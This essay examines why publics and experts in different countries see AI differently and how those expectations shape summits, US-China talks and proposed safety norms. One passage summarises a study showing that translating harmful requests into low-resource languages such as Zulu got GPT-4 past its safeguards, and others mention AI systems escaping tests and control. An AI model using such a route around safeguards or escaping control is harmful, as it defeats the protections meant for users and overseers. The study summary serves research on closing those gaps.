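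The polls seem to show a sudden change in whom people trust to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that, across 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. In 2026 China came first with 43 per cent, against 35 for the United States and 34 for the EU. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN ran the headline *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026).

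But the 2026 medians cover only seven middle-income countries, The News International reports, while nine of the 25 countries in the earlier survey were EU members. Much of the apparent reversal could come from surveying people in different countries. Some of it may be real, since Pew's Moira Fagan says favourable views of China have risen in many middle-income countries. Her explanation also suggests that people's answers about AI regulation partly reflect their views of China.

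Respect for a country's technology is separate from trust in it. The Next Web reports that in a poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries by the London consultancy Public First, China was seen as the most capable in AI but drew both strong trust and strong distrust.

### Which polls include China

Data on what people in China think is harder to find than data on what others think of China. Pew did not poll there in 2025. The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a collaboration of research institutes, includes India, South Africa and Taiwan in its latest data on AI, but not mainland China.

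In Ipsos's 2024 survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban, educated and wealthy than China's population, so the figure is weak evidence of what poorer, rural people think. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries, including China, by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, people in emerging economies trusted AI more than people in rich ones.

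### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction about the public | Prediction about experts |
|---|---|---|
| Income and growth | People in rich, slow-growing countries worry more | Experts in poorer countries put development first |
| Exposure | Opinion changes with news about AI and with use of it | Those closest to frontier laboratories expect the fastest change |
| Supply chain | People worry most where foreign AI could replace local work | Each community stresses the harms that come with its position |
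| Limits on speech | People sound more content than they are where criticism is risky | Experts avoid criticising their own state |
| Culture | Gaps remain between people with similar incomes and exposure | Experts share their public's attitudes |

### National income and growth

The clearest pattern in the polls is that people in richer countries are more pessimistic about AI. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* found this consistently in Pew's 2025 data. GZERO Media (2026) reports that people in advanced economies were also the most pessimistic in the Public First poll.

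One plausible reason is that people compare AI with what they have now. A villager who lives hours from a clinic compares a medical chatbot with getting no advice, while a Swede compares it with a doctor. A Swede with a secure salary also has more to lose if office work disappears.

The exceptions are large, however. South Korea and Israel are rich, yet more of their people are excited than concerned. Brazilians are just as worried as Americans, though their country is much poorer. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analyses ISSP data in which about 82 per cent of Filipinos worried that machines and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years, compared with about 43 per cent of people in rich Finland.

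Growth prospects do not explain the differences either. Japan's economy has grown slowly for decades, but its people were among the most comfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery in the ISSP survey. Income also changes too slowly to explain recent shifts in attitudes. Although Britain did not become much richer between 2023 and 2026, the balance of positive over negative feeling among Britons aged 18 to 24 fell from 62 per cent to 46 per cent over that period, according to The Next Web.

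### News about AI and experience of it

People in richer countries also hear more about AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that only 14 per cent of Indians and 12 per cent of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about it, compared with around half of adults in Japan, Germany and France. Fagan notes that people who know more about AI are more likely to expect it to eliminate jobs.

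The amount of news about AI can't fully explain the differences. In the 2026 survey, 48 per cent of Americans and 47 per cent of Canadians had heard a lot about AI. The share was above half in Japan, Germany, France and Singapore, none of which was among the most concerned countries. The content of the news may matter more. Gault points out that Americans spent months hearing company insiders warn that AI could end life on Earth. Economics Observatory notes that other English-speaking countries are nearly as sceptical as the United States. Shared news could explain this, although educated Indians, Nigerians and Ghanaians also read English.

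Using AI seems to have the opposite effect from reading about it. Gallup found that frequent users trusted AI more and worried less. Pablo Diego-Rosell, who wrote Gallup's report, told Gault that "we do not know which direction that relationship runs". Experience might reassure people, or people who already trust AI might use it more.

### Why country averages mislead

A pattern between countries can run in the opposite direction from the pattern among the people inside them. Consider two invented countries:

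| | Heard a lot about AI | Worried, among those who had | Worried, among the rest | Worried overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80% | 50% | 70% | 54% |
| Country B | 20% | 10% | 30% | 26% |

In both countries, informed people are less worried than uninformed people, by 20 points. Country A is better informed and yet twice as worried overall, so something else raises worry there, which could be any other difference between the two countries. The first and last columns on their own are misleading because they suggest that information causes worry.

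Axios reports that, across the world, men and highly educated people were more aware of AI and more excited about it, but the countries with the most awareness tended to be more worried.

The ISSP data give an idea of how much nationality matters. Bautista and colleagues find that differences between countries account for only 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in attitudes. In the statistical model they use, a logistic one, the usual formula for this share is

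share between countries = V ÷ (V + π²/3)

V measures how much countries differ, and π²/3 (about 3.29) represents the differences among individuals. If differences between countries account for 6 per cent of the total variation, V is about 0.21. If 60 per cent of people are worried in an average country, then about 70 per cent are worried in a country one standard deviation above the average, and about 49 per cent in a country one standard deviation below it.

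Nationality can therefore be a poor guide to what any one person thinks even when two countries differ by 21 points. When income, news, supply chains, speech and culture act on a whole country at once, their combined effect can explain only the small share of variation that lies between countries. The ISSP interviews took place at various times between late 2022 and early 2026, so some of the difference between countries may be due to when people were interviewed.

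Rich countries also tend to have older populations, more office jobs and more news about AI, and with only 37 countries, no statistical method can do much to separate the effects of these factors. Following the same people for several years would help more than adding another 20 countries, because researchers could see whether worry rose before or after someone started using AI or read that it threatened their job.

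### A country's place in the supply chain

Polls find Americans discontented with AI, even though American companies earn more from it than any other country's. A simple version of this explanation would predict the opposite. One reason may be that shareholders and engineers receive most of the profits, and nearly half of Americans expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor. People's views of AI may depend more on their own place in the economy than on their country's.

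India and the Philippines both sell office and telephone work to foreign companies that could automate it. Consistent with this, Filipinos were the most worried people in the ISSP survey on all three of its questions about AI. Indians were among the least concerned in Pew's survey, but India's technology services industry employs at most 8 million of the country's roughly one billion adults, or less than 1 per cent. Even if all of these workers were worried, they would barely affect the results of a national poll. The News International reports that younger Indians were more likely than older ones to expect job losses in 2026, so attitudes may be changing among people entering the labour market.

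A country's place in the AI supply chain explains its experts' priorities much better than it explains public feeling. Indian planners calculate what automation would do to software exports, and African researchers write about foreign companies that collect local data and sell the results back. Studying threats to an export industry is part of an economist's job in Delhi, but a shopkeeper in Patna has no particular reason to do it. The supply chain explains less well why some East African researchers write about human extinction, a risk that doesn't depend on whether a country imports its models.

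### Limits on what people may say

Censorship could make Chinese experts' survey answers differ from other experts' even if their beliefs are the same. A Chinese respondent who thinks the government's AI plans will go badly may prefer not to say so.

Survey designers check for this with a *list experiment*. They give half the respondents a list of, for example, four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same list with a sensitive statement added. Nobody reveals which statements they chose, but the difference between the two averages shows what share of people agree with the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7, about 60 per cent agree with the sensitive statement.

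Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). More than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but support was between 50 and 70 per cent in the list experiments. The questions were not about AI, and people probably feel freer to criticise a chatbot than the Party. But AI is a national priority in China, and asking people whether the government regulates it well is partly asking them to judge the government.

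Corvino and Li's survey of students at Tsinghua and Peking universities gives mixed evidence on whether fear shaped the students' answers. Surveillance came first among the risks that worried them, ahead of misinformation. Students too frightened to mention a sensitive subject would probably not have answered this way, although the respondents could have had companies or foreign governments in mind. More than 85 per cent wanted the government to regulate AI, which is a safe answer to give, though quite possibly sincere.

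Censorship seems to affect what Chinese experts say about some subjects much more than others. Senior scientists warn publicly that AI could destroy humanity, and a Party journal has discussed the same danger, so experts' statements about extinction can be taken more or less at face value. Criticizing the state's own use of AI to watch and censor people is far riskier, so their silence about political surveillance is weak evidence that they approve of it.

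Western experts also have reasons to be careful in what they say. An employee of an AI company may have signed a confidentiality agreement, or may own shares whose value depends on what investors believe. And censorship doesn't explain why Ghanaians or South Koreans are more excited than Canadians.

### Translation and response style

Some of the differences may come from how the questionnaire was translated. English "concerned" can mean either worried or interested. A Chinese version that used *guanxin* would ask whether people care about AI, and one that used *danxin* would ask whether they worry about it. A common check is to have a second translator put the question back into English, but this could miss the problem, because "concerned" is a reasonable translation of *guanxin*. Test interviews, in which a few people explain in their own words what they thought the question meant, work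 better.

The ISSP tries to limit such problems by giving every country the same questions in the same order, which local institutes translate. Its module also defines "digital technologies" to include AI, computer programs and robots. That helps respondents who have never heard the term "AI", but one person may picture a factory robot and another a chatbot.

*Response style* means a habit of answering in a certain way whatever the question. Some people tend to agree with any statement, and this matters for the Chinese students, 80 per cent of whom agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Suppose a fifth of them would have agreed with anything. The remaining 80 per cent of the sample must then supply the other 60 points, so the true level of agreement among them is

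60 ÷ 80 = 75 per cent

A majority remains after allowing for some respondents' habit of agreeing with statements, though it might not in a survey with a closer result. Survey designers can test for this habit by also asking some respondents whether AI will do more harm than good. If someone agrees with both that statement and its opposite, their answers are weak evidence of what they expect of AI.

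People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson (1995) compared high school students' answers on 57 seven-point scales. Students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint more often than North Americans did, and Americans were the most likely to choose the extremes. This could affect the ISSP results on driverless cars, because Bautista and colleagues count scores of 0 to 3 out of 10 as uncomfortable and 4 to 6 as neutral. A Japanese respondent who felt uncomfortable but avoided low numbers would be counted as neutral. In the 1995 study, though, these habits generally did not change how the countries compared on average.

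A stronger check is to ask everyone to rate the same imaginary people. Gary King and colleagues did this in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexicans did, but the order reversed once the researchers used the ratings of the imaginary people to adjust for different standards. A survey about AI could describe a clerk whose employer has bought software that does half her work, and ask how serious her problem is. If Indians rated it as less serious than Americans did, part of the gap in worry would come from how the two groups use the word "serious".

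### Culture

Culture is the easiest explanation to offer, but it can be circular, as when someone attributes Chinese optimism about AI to an optimistic Chinese culture. A cultural explanation needs a measure of culture that does not depend on attitudes to AI.

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), by Xiao Ge and colleagues at Stanford University, starts from a distinction psychologists make between two models of the self. In the independent model, which is more common among European Americans, a person stands apart from their surroundings and acts on them. In the interdependent model, which is more common in China, people and their surroundings shape one another. Ge and colleagues predicted that people with an independent model would want to control AI, and that those with an interdependent model would want to feel connected to it.

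Their two surveys supported this. When they imagined their ideal AI, Chinese respondents cared less than European Americans about controlling it and more about connecting with it. They were also more willing for AI to have influence of its own. African Americans resembled both groups. Because they live in the same country as the European Americans, with the same AI companies and laws, differences between countries can't explain the whole result, although differences in income or experience within the United States might.

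The surveys were preliminary and measured what people want from AI in their lives, not what they expect it to do. A woman in Chengdu who would like a household assistant with ideas of its own might still reject an AI system that nobody can switch off.

A smaller study compared how Germans and Chinese weigh risks against benefits. In *AI Perceptions Across Cultures* (2024), Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked 52 people in Germany and 60 in China to assess 71 statements about what AI might do in future. The Chinese group was more optimistic and the German group more cautious. Brauner and colleagues then estimated how strongly perceived risk and perceived benefit predicted the overall value that people saw in each development:

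China: value = −0.463 × risk + 0.484 × benefit

Germany: value = −0.337 × risk + 0.715 × benefit

On standardised scales, the Chinese participants gave risk and benefit almost equal weight, while the Germans gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk. The Chinese participants' optimism therefore didn't come from ignoring risk, and by this measure the cautious Germans gave risk relatively less weight. With so few participants, the result does little more than justify a larger study. Even a random sample of 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

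"Asian culture" is also too broad to explain much. In the ISSP survey, Japan and South Korea were the most comfortable with robots and driverless cars, and the Philippines was the least. Like income, culture doesn't easily explain the recent fall in enthusiasm among young Britons, because it seldom changes so much in three years. Culture may influence what people want AI to be like, and the evidence for that is better than the evidence that it explains who is worried.

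### Do experts follow their publics?

AI experts in the United States do not share the public's expectations of AI. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew surveyed 1,013 American AI experts and 5,410 other adults. Fifty-six per cent of the experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Sixty-four per cent of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39 per cent of the experts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still finds wide gaps between experts and the public on employment, the economy and health care.

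India may have the opposite gap. Government planners there have warned about technology jobs, while the public is among the least concerned in the world. In China, experts and the public seem closer together. The students at Tsinghua and Peking, many of whom will become experts, were about as positive as the Chinese adults in Ipsos' survey. This is only a rough comparison, because the questions were different and both samples were well educated. No African country has a similar pair of surveys.

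Researchers also differ less by region than the public does. Those educated in Asia were somewhat more hopeful than those educated in North America, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Indians and Americans in Pew's polls. The researchers read the same papers and attend the same conferences, which probably makes their opinions more alike.

What experts have read may shape their expectations of AI more than where they live. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two broad outlooks. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. While 78 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems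 with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

Field's result suggests that experts outside the US and Britain may worry less about AI because they have encountered fewer of the arguments about its dangers. Most of the literature on AI safety is in English and comes from a few American and British institutions. But the survey did not test this explanation by region, and people may just as well read about the dangers because they are already worried.

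Other evidence also counts against the explanation that regional differences come mainly from unfamiliar arguments. If they did, Asian-educated researchers should give lower probabilities of extinction than Western-educated ones, but in 2023 they gave slightly higher ones. The Chinese students fit the explanation better, since they ranked misaligned AI as the least likely of several causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and natural disasters. Researchers could test the explanation directly and cheaply by giving the same safety arguments, well translated, to randomly chosen experts in Beijing, Bengaluru, Nairobi and Boston, and checking whether their estimates moved closer to one another.

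## How differing expectations shape international rules

No global treaty governs AI. Since 2023, governments have signed voluntary declarations at a series of summits and created a forum at the United Nations (UN), and the United States and China have started talks. Each government's expectations of AI affect which subjects its diplomats raise, what they will give up, and how vague a text must be for everyone to sign it.

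### How expectations enter a negotiation

Governments that expect very capable AI soon tend to ask for tests and shutdown mechanisms, while those that expect to mainly import it ask for compute and training. A summit lasts only a few days, so the host's choice between these agendas matters a great deal.

Expectations also determine what each side will pay. Suppose an AI disaster would cost each of two countries 1,000 units, and a testing rule would prevent half of the damage. Country A's experts put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent, and Country B's put it at 1 per cent. The rule is then worth

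A: 0.10 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 50

B: 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 5

If the rule costs each country 20 units, A wants it and B doesn't. But if A gave B money, chips or training worth between 15 and 30 units, both would consider themselves better off.

Disagreement about AI's future can make a deal easier to reach. A sceptical government may accept a duty that begins only when AI passes some threshold, because it expects the duty never to apply, while a worried government values the same duty highly. This works less well if the sceptical government expects its own companies to cross the threshold eventually.

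When neither payment nor postponement is enough, diplomats look for wording that each side can read in its own way. In September 2026 the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints the two statements, which are otherwise almost identical. President Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI, but most specialists use it for machines far beyond human ability. A diplomat from a third country could therefore wrongly conclude that the two powers were discussing only such machines.

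### The summits: from safety to impact

| Summit | Emphasis | Who signed the main text | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda | No leading AI power |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Action, including investment and jobs | About 60 countries, including China and India | US, UK |
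| New Delhi, February 2026 | Impact, especially development and access | More than 80 countries, including the US, China and the UK | No leading AI power |

*The Seoul row refers to the ministers' statement.*

Britain kept the first summit narrow. The signatories at Bletchley warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and left most other subjects for later. In Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. The Chinese company Zhipu was one of them, although its government did not sign the ministers' statement.

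France and India co-chaired the Paris summit and widened its agenda. France wanted investment and AI that served the public interest, and India wanted poorer countries to have more influence. The United States and Britain, the two governments that refused to sign the declaration, had nearly opposite complaints. Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security.

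India then organised its own summit around "People, Planet and Progress". The New Delhi declaration attracted the most signatures, partly because its main initiatives were voluntary. The United States signed even though Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI.

The summits moved away from safety because the hosts changed, more developing countries took part, and American voters replaced a government that had supported safety talks with one that distrusted them. Changing forecasts cannot explain the move, because AI became much more capable between 2023 and 2026. Experts' expectations affect a summit only through the politicians who choose its agenda.

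### China's proposals and the UN

China's proposals are based on the expectation that AI will bring growth and that a few rich countries might keep it for themselves. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan covering data centres, open-source models, shared standards and safety. He also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. A foreign reporter questioning the foreign ministry in September 2026 described China's AI cooperation body as recently founded, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

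China also wants the UN to be the main forum for AI rules, where its proposals can win many votes from developing countries. The General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024, an American one about "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and a Chinese one about helping poorer states build AI capacity. Each country supported the other's text, so the two subjects are compatible, but each led on the one closer to its own expectations.

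In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum in which every member state can discuss non-military AI. It scheduled the first meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue gives small countries a chance to speak that they lack at invitation-only summits, but it cannot order companies to do anything.

China supports open forums partly in response to American alliances. In November 2026 the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. Asked about it, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed, exclusive circles, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). This principle appeals to countries outside such agreements and would also give Chinese companies access to more markets and chips.

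### Washington and Beijing

Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment argued that they should discuss AI because frontier models had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would soon have similar abilities. On this argument, the United States gains more from talks as its lead shrinks. China announced an AI dialogue after the meeting, but the United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* appeared.

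At their next meeting, in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold further talks in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

A near miss may have been one reason for the AI talks between American and Chinese officials. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN report that an American military analyst used a chatbot that wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as taking nuclear components to Iran. Special forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. CNN published the story on 18 September, and officials began eight hours of talks in New York two days later. Neither government has connected the two events, so the link is a guess based on the dates.

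The talks have avoided the hardest dispute, which is over controls on chip exports. Huxiu reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, ruled out discussing them. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Washington then announced new restrictions on AI chips around the time of the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen. A Chinese official who expects compute to decide national power would find it hard to treat safety and chips as separate subjects.

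In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination to keep AI "always" under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). On the same day, Trump opposed global regulation that might hold AI back (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). He also spoke of guardrails agreed with Xi. Trump's two positions are consistent if he wants a private arrangement between the two leading powers, which many other governments fear.

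China says it doesn't want such an arrangement. The reporter who asked about China's new organisation also suggested that the incident channel reflected American thinking, since it dealt only with safety and warnings between particular parties. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the UN should remain the main channel. China can take part in narrow talks with the United States while seeking wider support at the UN.

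### The Paris Call and a one-year deadline

Safety returned to the agenda in the autumn of 2026, after AI systems escaped tests and developers asked for a slowdown. In September, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of the Republic of Finland (2026). They asked for mandatory testing before release and for reports of serious incidents to be shared. They also proposed exploring an international institution that could set standards, help with verification and convene governments when AI crosses capability thresholds.

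Kenya's William Ruto and South Africa's Cyril Ramaphosa signed, as did leaders from Singapore, Kazakhstan and much of northern Europe. Their signatures are better evidence of African concern about frontier AI than Ramaphosa's speech alone, though the two presidents don't represent the whole continent. The United States, China and India are not among the signatories.

Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

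Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, although the US government did not. Google, Meta, and the governments of China and India did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer. Germany, Kenya and South Africa did not sign either, although they had supported the September call. The Paris Call therefore covers two leading American laboratories but not the main source of open-weight models.

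Developers promised to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This goes further than many domestic rules, which apply only once a model reaches the public. But the promise covers only operations "within their control", which excludes copies that other people have downloaded. Developers also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the text doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. The French group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacks strong enforcement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

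The signatories published the text while still revising it. Canada's version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent, while the French and Dutch versions add verification. The addition could become a burden for developers, because verification implies that outsiders may check their claims.

On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

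Whether a year seems quick depends on what one expects of AI. The EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act, even though its members already share a parliament and a court, so the framework would probably have to be short or leave most details for later. Someone who accepts the American forecasts of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 could still think the deadline is too late.

### Which norms can draw support

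An *alignment norm* is an international rule or shared expectation about how AI systems must behave or how developers must test them. The table ranks six candidate norms by how much support they have among the governments and companies that would have to carry them out. The ranking is a judgement, since nobody has polled governments on all six.

| Norm | Main supporters | Different aims behind the words |
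|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Nuclear and non-nuclear states | Control of the launch decision, or also of warning systems |
| Notice of serious incidents | US, China, Paris Call signatories | Runaway systems, military accidents or harmful content |
| Safety tests in many languages | India, African experts, some developers | Better service, or fewer ways round safeguards |
| Testing before release | Europe, Kenya, South Africa, some developers | Dangerous abilities, or forbidden speech |
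| Access to models and compute | China, India, African and Caribbean states | A gift, a sale or independence |
| Limits on capability | Some laboratories and campaigners | Safety, or a permanent lead |

In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) calls their statement helpful. Neither country gave up much by agreeing, because neither had an obvious reason to let software start a war. African states, which have a treaty keeping nuclear weapons off their continent, would suffer from such a war but control none of the arsenals.

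A person can make the final decision and still rely on a false warning from an AI system, as reportedly happened on a smaller scale in the cargo-ship incident. Guterres told the Security Council that putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications is "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His objection covers much more than the launch decision, and nuclear powers that want faster warnings will be reluctant to give up AI in these systems.

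Governments that expect very different futures can agree on incident reports because each wants to know about the other's accidents, but they do not agree on what counts as serious. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the two sides must first define major risks and serious loss of control, then settle what to report and how quickly. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

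The threshold for using an emergency line matters because small incidents are common. Huxiu cites a British count of 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July 2026, about ten a day. A line that carried them all would soon be useless. But if only threats to national security qualify, India and African states will hear little about the fraud and election fakes that worry them most.

Experts have different reasons to support testing AI models in many languages. Indian and African experts want models that work properly for their citizens, while safety researchers want to close a gap in safeguards. Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach demonstrated this gap in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023). They translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data, then translated the answers back. GPT-4 gave harmful help for about 1 per cent of the requests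 in English and 53 per cent in Zulu. Newer models may do better, but testing in Zulu could help a laboratory in California find weaknesses in its own safeguards, as well as help Zulu speakers.

At the New Delhi summit, several developers promised to strengthen tests in different languages and settings. These tests cost far less than new data centres, so they are a good candidate for early agreement. Finding enough qualified speakers to write and grade them would be harder, especially for languages with few speakers.

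US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Gilad Abiri, writing for a Chinese audience in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the two countries go further and discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

If a treaty required "safety testing" without specifying what to test for, Beijing could count its existing content tests for chatbots and Washington could count tests for hacking ability. Both would comply without learning much about each other's models. Listing the abilities to test for, such as helping to make biological weapons, would avoid this, but it would also give hostile readers some idea of what to look for.

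Poorer states want a norm on access to AI more than any other norm, but the countries and companies that have the computing power would have to pay for it. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of AI chips, funded by governments, businesses and philanthropies. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI "on its own terms".

An American company can offer access to AI by selling subscriptions, and a Chinese one by releasing its model's weights, but neither necessarily enables a country to build its own. The September call is narrower still, promising all regions access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation", but not to chips.

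More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have demanded a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*), and OpenAI has proposed shared limits on AI capability. The American, Chinese and Indian governments are much less willing to accept limits. They may accept no more than a duty to meet when AI crosses a capability threshold, since this would not oblige them to stop development.

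### Whose values should a model follow?

Rules about how a model should behave depend on whose intentions it should serve. If it always obeys its user, it will help some people commit crimes, but if it always follows its developer, a few companies in California and China will influence how billions of people get advice.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's answers to questions from international opinion surveys with people's answers. By default, the model's answers most resembled those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking it to answer as someone from another country changed the results but sometimes produced stereotypes. Translating the questions did not reliably bring its answers closer to those of people who spoke the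 language.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that designers need fair principles that people with different beliefs could accept, and don't need to find the one true morality. Human rights are an obvious starting point, because most governments already say they support them. But governments that agree on a right in the abstract often disagree about how it applies in a particular case, and chatbots have to answer questions about particular cases.

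Voting would not settle the matter either. Imagine one country of 1.4 billion people in which 30 per cent want AI to answer a certain kind of question, another of 340 million in which 80 per cent do, and ten countries of 10 million in which 60 per cent do. If every person counts equally, the share in favour is

(420 + 272 + 60) ÷ 1,840 ≈ 41 per cent

and the answer is no. If every country has one vote, 11 of the 12 say yes. The people have the same opinions in both cases, so the choice of voting rule decides the result. China and India would have good reason to prefer the first rule, and small African states the second.

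Regional values are not a solution, because people and governments within a region disagree. South Africa allows same-sex marriage, while Uganda passed a law in 2023 that punishes homosexuality severely. A gay teenager in Kampala who asks a chatbot for advice may want an answer that his government forbids. A model "aligned with African values" would still have to either give that answer or withhold it.

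Chinese rules openly require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Many Western experts regard this as censorship, but a Chinese official could reply that American models spread American assumptions too. The official would be partly right, since Durmus and colleagues found a tilt towards American assumptions. The two cases still differ, because an American user can criticise the government's preferred answers or build a model that gives different ones.

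International negotiators could leave most of these disputes unresolved. A model can refuse to help anyone make a biological weapon, and let its operators shut it down, whatever it has learned about marriage or religion. But governments would still argue about which issues to leave out of the rules, because some of them call political criticism a threat to security.

### Common rules or regional ones

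The case for a few common rules is that some harms cross borders easily. A hacker in one country can use a model from a second to attack a hospital in a third, so strict rules in the hospital's country offer little protection. A short list is also easier to sign and check. The objection is that countries with frontier laboratories would probably write the list and treat their own worries as universal. Under their list, a faked recording that changes an election in Sierra Leone might never count as a serious international incident.

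Regional variation in AI rules would let governments test for the harms they know. Indian evaluators could look for caste discrimination, and Kenyan evaluators for scams against mobile money users. Governments could also learn from one another's mistakes before copying a rule. But a developer might release a dangerous model from the country with the weakest rules, and a government could use "local values" to justify censoring its critics.

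Small countries also risk losing developers if each requires its own test. A developer that spends $5 million a year on one country's test and earns only $3 million there will leave. If ten such countries accept one shared test, the developer earns $30 million across them and has a reason to stay. African governments would therefore gain more from regional rules than from 54 national ones.

An international agreement could combine the two approaches by standardizing how to test and report while letting regions add their own questions. The Paris Call's signatories promised to publish evaluation results in a standard format and create a shared public repository, which would help. But countries without compute or trained evaluators would still have to rely on others' results.

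### Safety duties in return for access

Under one proposed bargain, poorer states would accept safety duties and rich states would provide compute, models and training. Differing expectations make this plausible, since governments that fear an AI disaster should be willing to pay for the cooperation of governments that fear it less. The bargain could also be cheap. If an installed AI chip costs $40,000, a regional pool of 10,000 chips would cost $400 million before electricity and staff, or about 0.06 per cent of the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend on AI in 2026.

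Similar bargains have a mixed record. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, developing countries agreed to stop using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and received extra time and, later, money to help them do it. They largely kept their promises. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. India refused to join because the treaty allowed five countries to keep theirs, and in 2008 it gained access to civilian nuclear trade anyway. Indian officials could reasonably conclude that a country can benefit from staying out of an unequal agreement.

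A bargain on AI also has a weakness that the ozone treaty did not, because most African states have no frontier laboratory to regulate and their promises would prevent few accidents now. They could offer other things, such as inspecting large data centres on their territory, reporting incidents and running tests in their own languages. These would become more valuable as cheaper methods allowed more countries to train powerful models.

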